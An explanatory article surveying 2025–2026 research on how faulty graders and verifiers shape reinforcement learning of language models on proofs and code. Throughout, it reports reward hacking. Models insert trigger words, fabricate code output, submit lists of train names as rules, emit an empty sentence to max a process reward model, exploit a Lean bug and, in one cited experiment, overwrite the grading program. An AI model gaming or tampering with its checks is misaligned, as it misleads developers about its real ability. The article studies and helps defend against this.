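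The models' scores agreed with the experts' partly because both used the same marking schemes. When the researchers gave o3 a newly generated scheme instead, its average error rose from 0.96 to between 1.16 and 1.20 points. The experts could also consult an AI-generated judgment while grading, which may have moved their scores closer to the models'.

### University mathematics and newer judges

Model judges are much more lenient than experts on university-level proofs. Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, had 48 experts grade more than 1,300 proofs in ten subjects, which took over 1,000 hours. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Seven models then graded the same proofs, including these three:

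| Judge | All proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

The two approximate figures follow from the other rates. DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was the closest to the experts', but only because the flawed proofs it passed partly offset the sound proofs it failed. Of the seven judges, GPT-5.2 Pro passed the smallest share of flawed proofs, but about one in six of the proofs it passed was still flawed. If only 20% of a policy's proofs were sound, 62% of the proofs GPT-5.2 Pro passed would be flawed at the same error rates.

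The bias also depended on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick graded proofs 0.36 higher on average than the experts did, on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 graded about 0.15 lower than the experts, who accept routine steps that a proof leaves out. A policy trained on several subjects with one judge could therefore be graded by a different standard in each.

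Gonzalez and colleagues also tried a stricter rubric that penalized the use of advanced theorems without proof. It hardly affected how well GPT-5.2 Pro's scores matched the experts' (a correlation of 0.67 instead of 0.69), and they conclude that better instructions won't fix a judge. But this experiment compared two detailed rubrics, so it doesn't show how GPT-5.2 Pro would have done without a rubric, and having one made a big difference to o3.

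More recent studies agree that judges do better at pass-or-fail decisions than at exact scores. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave judges olympiad proofs along with a reference solution. Claude Opus 4.7 matched the human pass-or-fail decision 85.5% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B, a small open model, matched it 87.5% of the time. Failing every proof would have matched it 71.5% of the time. Grading 200 proofs cost $32.45 with Claude and $0.32 with GPT-OSS-120B, a difference that matters when training requires millions of verdicts. Grayzel also tested a stricter rule on the full set of 1,000 proofs, passing a proof only if three cheap judges all approved it. Human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs that this rule passed, and the rule rejected 22% of the proofs that human graders had passed.

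In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured agreement on exact scores using weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two experts reached 0.76. Models stayed below 0.70 with a reference solution and marking scheme, and reached at most 0.53 without them. The test had only 48 solutions to six problems, and the researchers made them by planting errors in correct proofs, so the errors may differ from those a policy makes.

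Proofs written by people seem even harder for models to grade. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which used students' solutions, no model gave the same grade as the expert more than 38% of the time, while human graders matched each other 82% of the time.

### Training a policy with a proof verifier

DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training. Ten months after R1's release, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) described how the company had trained a policy on proofs, using a learned judge that needs no reference solution.

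The first step was to train a verifier. The researchers collected 17,503 proof problems from online contest archives and had a DeepSeek model write proofs. Experts scored a sample of the proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and then score it. For a correctly formatted response, the reward was $1-|s'-s|$, where $s$ is the expert's score and $s'$ is the verifier's.

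**Step 2: check the reported faults.** Under that reward, a verifier could correctly give a bad proof 0, invent the fault that justified the score, and still earn full marks. In the Qwen study of rationale consistency, judges trained only on their verdicts gave worse reasons, and DeepSeek's remedy is similar to Qwen's. Experts scored the verifier's written analyses, and DeepSeek used those scores to train a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. DeepSeek then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a right verdict with an invented fault could earn nothing. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores. But the meta-verifier produced those quality scores, and the verifier had been trained to raise them.

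**Step 3: train the policy to write and assess proofs.** When Shao and colleagues asked a policy to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found faults. They therefore rewarded both parts. If the verifier gives the proof a score of $s$, the policy gives its own proof $s'$, and $m$ is the quality of the policy's self-assessment, the reward for a correctly formatted response is

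$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

The table shows what this pays when the self-assessment is otherwise well argued ($m=1$):

| Verifier's score for the proof | Policy's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A failed proof receives a reward of 0.24 if its self-assessment marks it as failed, and zero if the self-assessment marks it as correct. A repaired proof receives far more, so the reward encourages the policy to look for faults before it finishes. The self-assessment also provides a training signal when every proof in a GRPO group fails, because responses with accurate self-assessments still score higher than the others.

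"Honest" here means agreeing with the verifier. If the verifier overlooks an error, the policy earns full reward for overlooking it too.

The fourth step was to label new proofs automatically. As the policy improved, its errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. The researchers ran the verifier many times on each new proof and had the meta-verifier check every analysis that reported a fault. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed none of the reported faults, the proof received a score of 1. The researchers sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and spot checks found that the labels agreed well with expert judgment. Running the verifier many times helps catch faults that it detects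 only some of the time, but a proof whose faults it never detects is labelled 1, which trains the next verifier to approve those faults.

The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematical experts graded these proofs, so the grades are independent of the system's own verifier. The results also depend on a large search, in which the model started with 64 proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. The contest scores therefore show that the whole system can write valid proofs, but not how much each reward contributed.

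### What Lean guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the *kernel* checks that a proof follows from the stated assumptions and the rules of logic. The kernel is an outcome verifier, but the outcome it checks is the whole derivation, so it rejects a proof with an invalid step even if the final answer is right. The main drawback is that the policy has to write in Lean. In 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost 83% of a set of Putnam problems in ordinary language, while the best openly available Lean prover solved under 19%. A more elaborate private system reached 50% the same year.

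The kernel guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. For example, Lean treats plain numerals as whole numbers by default, and whole-number division drops the remainder. Both 16/64 and 1/5 then equal 0, so Lean will accept a proof that 16/64 = 1/5, which is true for whole-number division but not for fractions.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe several other ways for a formal statement to go wrong:

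- **Missing assumptions.** A textbook exercise concerns a finite-dimensional vector space, but the Lean version omits "finite-dimensional".
- **Missing parts.** A problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal. The Lean version asks only for the inequality.
- **Special conventions.** Lean defines 2/0 as 0, and 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, so a formula can look right and mean something else.
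- **Contradictory assumptions.** Anything follows from a contradiction, so a short proof that the assumptions conflict "proves" the theorem, whatever it says.

Omitted assumptions seem to be especially common. In an audit of machine-generated lemmas, *MathlibLemma* (2026) classified 31 problematic statements, 25 of which omitted assumptions.

### Faulty statements in practice

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five widely used Lean benchmarks, which contained about 10,000 problems across their released versions. The checks produced 4,833 findings, but most are warnings, such as a division without a guarantee that the divisor isn't zero. In 398 cases, the program proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample. Half of those were unsafe uses of axioms in a single benchmark, and the totals count a problem once for each version it appears in. The audit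 therefore shows that faults are widespread but doesn't give an error rate.

Faulty statements can raise or lower a model's score. The researchers corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written. Two provers that had solved none of the originals solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. In another benchmark, where many statements were weaker than intended, repairs lowered the success rates. In training, an impossible statement would provide no signal, while a statement that is too weak would reward the policy for proving something easier.

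A well-known example is Problem 124 on a list of open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI system called Aristotle proved the formal version in Lean, but the proof was trivial because the formal statement was weaker than what Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until then.

A model that reviews the translation can also miss contradictory assumptions. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a Lean version of a formula from a standard online reference on mathematical functions. A model translated the Lean statement back into ordinary language, and the result passed as faithful to the original. A later review of the proof found that two of its assumptions contradicted each other. The project now tests for this mechanically by replacing the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and running the proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended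 on the conclusion, and the assumptions probably conflict.

The software around the kernel can fail too. In versions of Lean before 4.20, a bug in one command let a proof appear to succeed when the kernel hadn't checked it. At least three of the proofs reported for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning, relied on this bug. A benchmark can also store an unproved theorem as an axiom, which a prover can then cite instead of proving the theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend fixed versions of Lean, a check of which axioms each proof uses, and a strict list of permitted commands.

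So with Lean, the hard part is judging the statement rather than the proof. This helps in training, because an expert can check a statement once and developers can then use it to grade any number of proofs. The advantage shrinks if a model has to write a new formal statement for every answer. In one such system, cited by Gupta and Joshi, 84.5% of the accepted answers were right. Models can help find faulty statements, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

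## How a grader's errors change what is learned

In their survey, Gupta and Joshi sort graders' mistakes by their effect on training. Random errors mostly slow learning. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger stall training or ruin the policy. Errors that affect particular problems, and that the policy can't trigger, lower accuracy gradually or hardly at all. A grader's error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to the policy that training will produce.

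### Why random errors mostly slow learning

Let $a$ be the false-accept rate and $b$ the false-reject rate, and suppose that each error is a coin toss whose odds depend only on whether the response is right. A wrong response then earns $a$ on average, and a right one earns $1-b$. With a true reward $r^*$ of 0 or 1, one formula covers both:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = a + (1-a-b)\,r^*$$

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. If a share $s$ of the responses are right, that average is $a + (1-a-b)s$, so $a$ cancels. A right response ends up $(1-a-b)(1-s)$ above the average, where a perfect grader would have put it $1-s$ above. A wrong response ends up $(1-a-b)s$ below, instead of $s$. The errors shrink both differences by the same factor, which statisticians call Youden's index:

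$$J = 1-a-b$$

On MATH-500, Cai and colleagues measured $a=0$ and $b=0.104$ for their rule-based checker, so $J=0.896$. For their language model they measured $a=0.336$ and $b=0.162$, so $J=0.502$, and its rewards separate right answers from wrong ones about half as well as a perfect grader's would.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the factor. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong responses is $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the grader's rewards. For the two checkers, in a large group, the formula gives these gaps:

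| Share of responses that are right | Perfect grader | Rule-based checker | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.50 | 2.34 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.02 |
| 80% | 2.50 | 1.99 | 1.14 |

With a weak policy, the rule-based checker preserves 93% of the gap between right and wrong answers that a perfect grader would give, while the language model grader preserves only 40%. The language model mistakenly rewards some of the many wrong answers, which raises the standard deviation of the rewards without separating right answers from wrong ones.

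At $J=0$, right and wrong responses earn the same average reward, so the updates have no consistent direction. When $J<0$, wrong responses earn more on average, and training makes them more common. Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems and adding random errors to the test results. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

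| $J$ | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The two graders with $J=0.3$ gave different results, possibly because of the division by the standard deviation. In a group of eight, on a problem that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, the expected gap is 0.75 if all the errors are false rejects and 0.60 if they are all false accepts. Rad and colleagues say the difference supports their predicted long-run rates of learning. But those rates predict faster learning with a grader that makes no false rejects, which did worse here. The runs may have been too short for the long-run rates to apply.

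As long as $J$ is positive, the theory predicts that accuracy will eventually reach the same level as with a perfect grader. At $J=0.5$ it would take roughly twice as many steps. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate", but their experiments can't confirm it, because every run stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisy graders still behind. The prediction also depends on conditions that real training often breaks:

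- The policy must already solve the problem some of the time, or there is nothing to reinforce.
- Training must not penalize drift from a reference model. With a penalty, the policy settles where the push from the rewards balances the pull towards the reference. A smaller $J$ means a weaker push, so accuracy stays lower however long training lasts.
- Errors must not depend on what the response contains, apart from whether it is right.

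Results under random errors vary widely. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a Qwen model scored 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped and 75.9% when none were. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Gupta and Joshi also report losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), where training had a drift penalty and a fixed length.

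### Errors that the policy can trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied errors that follow a rule. Their task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so a program could grade every answer exactly. They planted one kind of error at a time in that program and trained two base models for 500 steps. This is how often the models then solved new problems in one attempt:

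| Planted error | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo 3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
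| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Sampling less randomly alone raised the untrained Qwen model's score from 20.6% to 53.3%, so its scores of 64% and 69% after training reflect less learning than they seem to.

The systematic false rejects did little lasting harm, because a policy can learn to avoid them. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every response in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to insert repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at the arithmetic. But if a checker rejects everything in a subject, the policy gets no signal there and learns nothing.

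False accepts did more damage. When near misses counted as right, the checker was accepting almost all of the policy's wrong answers by about step 50. Nearly every rollout then had the same reward, so learning stalled. Rewarding the word "Certainly" had a similar effect, and the models put it at the start of otherwise normal solutions. To use the word "python", they wrote code they couldn't run and made up its output. Training reinforced this habit until the models stopped doing arithmetic. Learning collapsed even when the false-accept rate started very low, so $J$ measured before training would have predicted almost normal learning.

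To explain why one word stalled training and the other ruined it, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger $t$. They grade the responses correctly, compute each one's advantage $A^*$, and average over the set $S_t$ of responses that contain the trigger:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Take a group of eight with two right answers, whose advantages are +1.73 for right and −0.58 for wrong. If the trigger appears in both right answers and one wrong one, $C$ is +0.96. If it appears only in wrong answers, $C$ is −0.58. The researchers then ran the OLMo experiment again with dozens of three-word triggers, including these four:

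| Trigger | Share of responses before training | $C$ | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases that accompany correct work spread through the responses and cause a plateau, whether they are common or rare at first. A common phrase that accompanies bad work causes collapse. For example, when the phrase was "reason step by", the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. A rare phrase of this kind tends to disappear before the model learns to exploit it.

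The same error can therefore be disastrous for one policy and harmless for another. A version of Qwen that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so that error had no effect on it. Fewer errors don't always lead to better results. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at the start, but the results were worse, probably because the rewards pushed every estimate in the same direction.

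Making the trigger unreliable helped. When "python" worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't collapse completely, and at 50% the policies didn't exploit the word at all. Using the exact checker on every tenth step turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the policies usually kept the trigger alongside correct reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter model showed the same patterns of delay, plateau and collapse. These results come from planted errors in one arithmetic task, and real graders may have several faults that interact.

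### Errors in a real test suite

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect of naturally occurring grader errors. MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and some wrong programs pass them. A later project added about a hundred more tests per task. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 tasks, rewarding it for passing the original tests in five runs and the extra tests in five others. Each run lasted 400 steps. Zhang preregistered the main analysis, including the largest acceptable loss of 1.5 points.

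The original tests gave 8.37 points more training reward than the extra tests. On 292 held-out tasks, scored with the extra tests, the policies trained on the extra tests were ahead by 0.20 points, with an upper bound of 0.75. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. About 48% were wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 60%. Most of the others failed because of problems with the extra tests or how they were run, such as rejecting correct code or using invalid inputs. The experiment therefore compares two imperfect graders, and its small gap doesn't show how either would compare with a perfect one.

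Even so, the policy was earning rewards for programs with real bugs, though their share barely changed during training. Programs that failed the extra tests made up 14.5% of the rewarded ones in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the policy hadn't settled on one exploit. A preregistered follow-up of 800 steps, with two other model families, also found no increase, although it could have missed a modest one in one of the families.

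The result probably differs from Egashira's because writing "Certainly" earned a reward on every problem, whereas a weak test accepts particular wrong programs for a particular task. A correct program for that task usually earns the reward too, so $J$ remains positive. The errors were also concentrated in the tasks that Zhang had identified as leaky before training, where they made up 45.9% of rewarded programs, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. Sixteen sampled solutions per task were enough to identify most of the leaks, so such an audit takes little compute. The models were small and the runs short, so a stronger policy might still learn to exploit tests like these.

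### "Good enough" and "destructive"

Two papers from spring 2026 have titles that seem to contradict each other. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on MBPP and randomly reversed the test results for whole groups of rollouts. Reversing every result in a group reverses every advantage. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is

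$$(1-p)A - pA = (1-2p)A$$

which is $J$ again, with both error rates equal to $p$. With 20% of groups reversed, the policy's score was within a point of the clean run's, though the uncertainty allows a loss of up to 2.9 points. At 30% the loss was about two points, and from 40% it was large. Errors in individual rollouts seemed to do more harm, because they scramble the ranking within a group. At a rate of 10%, the best score averaged 0.864 with individual errors and 0.891 with whole-group ones, but only two runs tested the individual errors.

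Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested the effect of wrong reference answers. They started from a dataset that used a Qwen model's supposedly wrong answers as references, and removed those that were actually right. Training on the remaining 12,769 problems gave accuracy 8 to 10 points lower than training on correct references, and no better than rewarding every response that put an answer in a box. With 10% of the references wrong, accuracy was about 1.5 points lower than with correct references. Using random numbers as references did the most harm, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its accuracy before training.

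A wrong reference produces errors every time its problem comes up, whereas Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time. With 20% of groups reversed, a problem in their experiments still gave correct rewards four times out of five. Suppose instead that a problem has a wrong reference, and the policy solves it in 40% of attempts and matches the wrong reference in another 30%. The checker then rejects every right answer ($b=1$) and accepts half of the wrong ones ($a=0.5$), so $J$ is −0.5 for that problem throughout training. If only a tenth of the problems are like this, the average $J$ is still high, even though those problems teach the wrong answer.

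Both titles overstate the results. Plesner and colleagues say that their experiments don't establish a general tolerance threshold or cover persistent errors. They also trained policies with two language-model judges, whose errors do depend on the response. The policy trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached 0.871, close to the clean run's 0.900. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, a policy trained entirely on wrong references was still more accurate than the untrained model on a first attempt, but it solved fewer problems when given several attempts.

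Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human errors. They found and corrected mistakes in 372 of 600 examples in a dataset for turning questions into database queries. Across five base models, training on the original examples gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

Knowing the error rates helps with random errors but not with wrong references. If a designer knows the error rates $a$ and $b$, the corrected reward $(\tilde r - a)/J$ equals the true reward on average. GRPO's normalization would cancel this correction, so the published methods apply theirs after normalizing. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates these rates from a small labelled sample, and Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics. The method assumes that $J$ is positive and that errors depend only on whether the response is right. Wrong references violate the second assumption,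 and in Zhu and Kang's tests a similar correction failed on them even when it used the true error rates.

### What the training record can't reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that a developer cannot, in general, detect false accepts by watching the training run if the grader is the only source of information about correctness. Two worlds could have the same policy, problems and grader, but with every accepted response right in one and some wrong in the other. The grader gives the same rewards in both, so training produces statistically identical records of rollouts, rewards and updates. Any alarm computed from those records is equally likely to go off in either world, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

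The same idea also implies that even if the developer knows some accepted responses are wrong, no method that uses only the record is guaranteed to identify them. Nor is any such method guaranteed to make the wrong responses rarer without making right ones rarer too, because the record is also consistent with the right and wrong responses being swapped. A mathematician can still find an error in a rollout by using knowledge that the grader's rewards don't contain.

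Reward can also rise while the share of responses that are both accepted and correct falls. If the grader accepts 50% of responses and a fifth of those are wrong, 40% of all responses are accepted and correct. If acceptance later rises to 70% but half of the accepted responses are wrong, only 35% are accepted and correct. Moya and colleagues show that an increase in the proportion of accepted responses that are wrong can lead to further increases. As that proportion grows, wrong responses contribute more to the update, although other effects can outweigh this.

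Their remedy is to check some accepted responses independently and use the results to correct each update. Let $g$ be the ordinary update direction, which raises the acceptance rate, and let $h$ be the direction that makes the errors found in the audit more likely. The corrected update is

$$g - \lambda\, P_\perp h$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength and $P_\perp$ removes the part of $h$ that lies along $g$. The correction then leaves the growth of the acceptance rate unchanged. If the grader has no false rejects, as the analysis assumes, every accepted response is either right or an accepted error, so whatever the correction takes from the errors goes to the right answers. The guarantee requires accurate audits that cover every error the policy makes, and a correction strong enough to outweigh the pressure from the grader's rewards.

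Moya and colleagues tested the correction on a half-billion-parameter Qwen model that had to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong. After ordinary GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were right. With the correction, 97.2% were right when the audit covered every accepted response, and 95.2% when it covered a quarter of them. However, the researchers designed the task to be exploited, and the audits contained no errors. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses would also be a lot of work in a large run. If the grader had accepted half of R1-Zero's rollouts, a quarter of those would have been about 670,000 responses.

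### Random rewards that seemed to work

According to the theory, a policy should learn nothing from rewards assigned by coin toss, because $J$ is zero. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and most of the Qwen model's gain disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

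Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that GRPO's limit on each update favours what the model already tends to do, and this Qwen model often reasons in code, which helps it. Another is that the test problems were in its training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination, and argues that under random rewards, the limit on updates mainly changes how varied the model's output is and provides no information about correctness. Similar gains outside the Qwen family support a third explanation, that stronger models benefit in general.

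*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) supports the idea that such training brings out abilities the model already has. The researchers trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also contained an instruction to solve a math problem. Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. The rewards were uninformative with or without the instruction, so the difference must have come from what the instruction elicited. Researchers who train with a faulty grader and see accuracy rise therefore need a comparison with random rewards before they can credit the grader.

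Few studies can rule this problem out. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Zhu and Kang's main mathematics results come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself, although two of their tests were newer than the model. The evidence on triggers is less vulnerable to it, because Egashira and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems and found the same patterns in OLMo. Zhang's main findings about training rewards also held in three model families. But Gupta and Joshi found that trained policies rarely had more than 32 billion parameters and that several central results came from a single run. They found no training studies of faulty graders on long tasks in which a model works as an agent.

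## What models learn to do to please each kind of grader

Egashira and colleagues planted faults in a grader, and their models learned to exploit them by writing "Certainly" or "python". Ordinary graders have unintended faults, and models learn habits from those too. The habits differ between answer checkers, process reward models and learned judges because each leaves different things unchecked.

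### Answer checkers: lists instead of rules

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies puzzles whose answer is a rule. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a short logical rule that matches the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Because many differently written rules can be correct, the checker applies the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle instead of comparing text, and accepts the rule if it gives every train the correct label.

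A policy can pass this check by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a pattern. To catch such answers, the researchers tested each one again on a copy of the puzzle with the trains and cars renamed and nothing else changed. A rule about red cars still works on the copy, but a list of the old names fails. The researchers called an answer a shortcut if it passed the original check and failed the second one.

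The table covers the 250 hardest puzzles. Its last column is the sum of the genuine rules and the shortcuts, which is the score the original checker would have given.

| Model | Genuine rules | Shortcuts | Passes the label check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 8% | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 77% |
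| OLMo 3.1, 32 billion parameters | 2% | 7 | 5% |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion parameters | 2% | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 1% |

GPT-5 nano would easily beat GPT-5 if graded by the label check alone, although nano found a genuine rule for only 3% of the puzzles. More reasoning made both shortcuts and genuine rules more common. Across all 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 mini took no shortcuts at low effort and more than 80 at high effort.

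Some of the lists were written as rules. In one answer, GPT-5 classified a train as eastbound if it had any of several particular cars, which it named instead of describing. Helff and colleagues suspect that training favours hiding the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for a rule, and this is the closest a list of names can come to one.

The researchers attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because models trained without it took none. That comparison is fairly weak, since they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. GPT-5 nano alone also took 368 of the 500 shortcuts, and two OLMo 3 models with this kind of training took none, though OLMo 3.1, which had the same training for longer, took 13.

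Better evidence comes from a training experiment by Helff and colleagues, who trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model for about 500 steps. One copy was rewarded on the original puzzles and the other on the renamed ones, up to a maximum of 10 points. After about step 250, the first copy's reward kept rising while its score on renamed puzzles levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points. For the copy rewarded on renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero. This was one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle, but the runs differed only in the checker.

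Renaming fixed this without grading the reasoning. A list of names is a wrong answer that the checker accepts, so a better outcome verifier can reject it. Renaming would not catch miracle steps, where the answer is right and only the derivation is bad.

A policy that works with files may also be able to change the checker. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a small model, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite the program grading it. By the end, it was tampering in 99.9% of rollouts and solving 1.2% of the problems. In another experiment with an editable test program, however, only two of eight runs learned to tamper through reinforcement learning alone.

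### Process reward models: elaborate mistakes and an empty sentence

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on 2024 AIME problems, with a PRM's score as the only reward. They tried two PRMs. A small one from Skywork estimates at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and the reward was its score for the last step. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM looks for wrong steps, and the reward was its lowest step score.

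With the Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%, or about one AIME problem in 30. The policy had learned to write elaborate solutions that were wrong. To see how much of the reward came from the wording, the researchers collected the policy's solutions to 2025 AIME problems, rephrased them without changing the mathematics, and scored them again:

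| Solutions | Average PRM score |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training had added 0.395 to the score, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that, or 43%. The other 57% could reflect anything that survives rephrasing, such as the number of steps or the kind of calculation the policy attempts. It isn't necessarily better reasoning, since accuracy hardly changed during training. Attributing the 43% to wording also assumes that rephrasing doesn't lower scores by itself. On ordinary solutions, it lowered Skywork's scores by only 0.02 on average, although that test used a larger version of the PRM.

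With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy gave the same response to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

That sentence contains no mistake, so a PRM that looks for mistakes does not penalize it. Using the lowest step score as the reward made this worse. A real attempt at an AIME problem has many steps, and one bad step is enough to lower the reward, whereas a response with a single harmless step avoids that risk. GRPO then could not correct this, because a group of identical rollouts provides no training signal.

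Qwen's PRM had done well on *ProcessBench*, but that benchmark consists of genuine attempts at problems, and finding the first error in an attempt is a different skill from noticing that there is no attempt. Tiwari and colleagues also edited ordinary solutions to see what 7-billion-parameter PRMs from both developers would notice. The table shows the average change in score:

| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
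|---|---|---|
| Change the numbers in the problem but not in the solution | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add a false assumption to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Delete the problem | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Qwen's PRM was much better at detecting false assumptions, but it gave nearly the same score when the problem was removed from its input. A grader whose scores depend so little on the problem is unlikely to penalize a response for making no progress on it.

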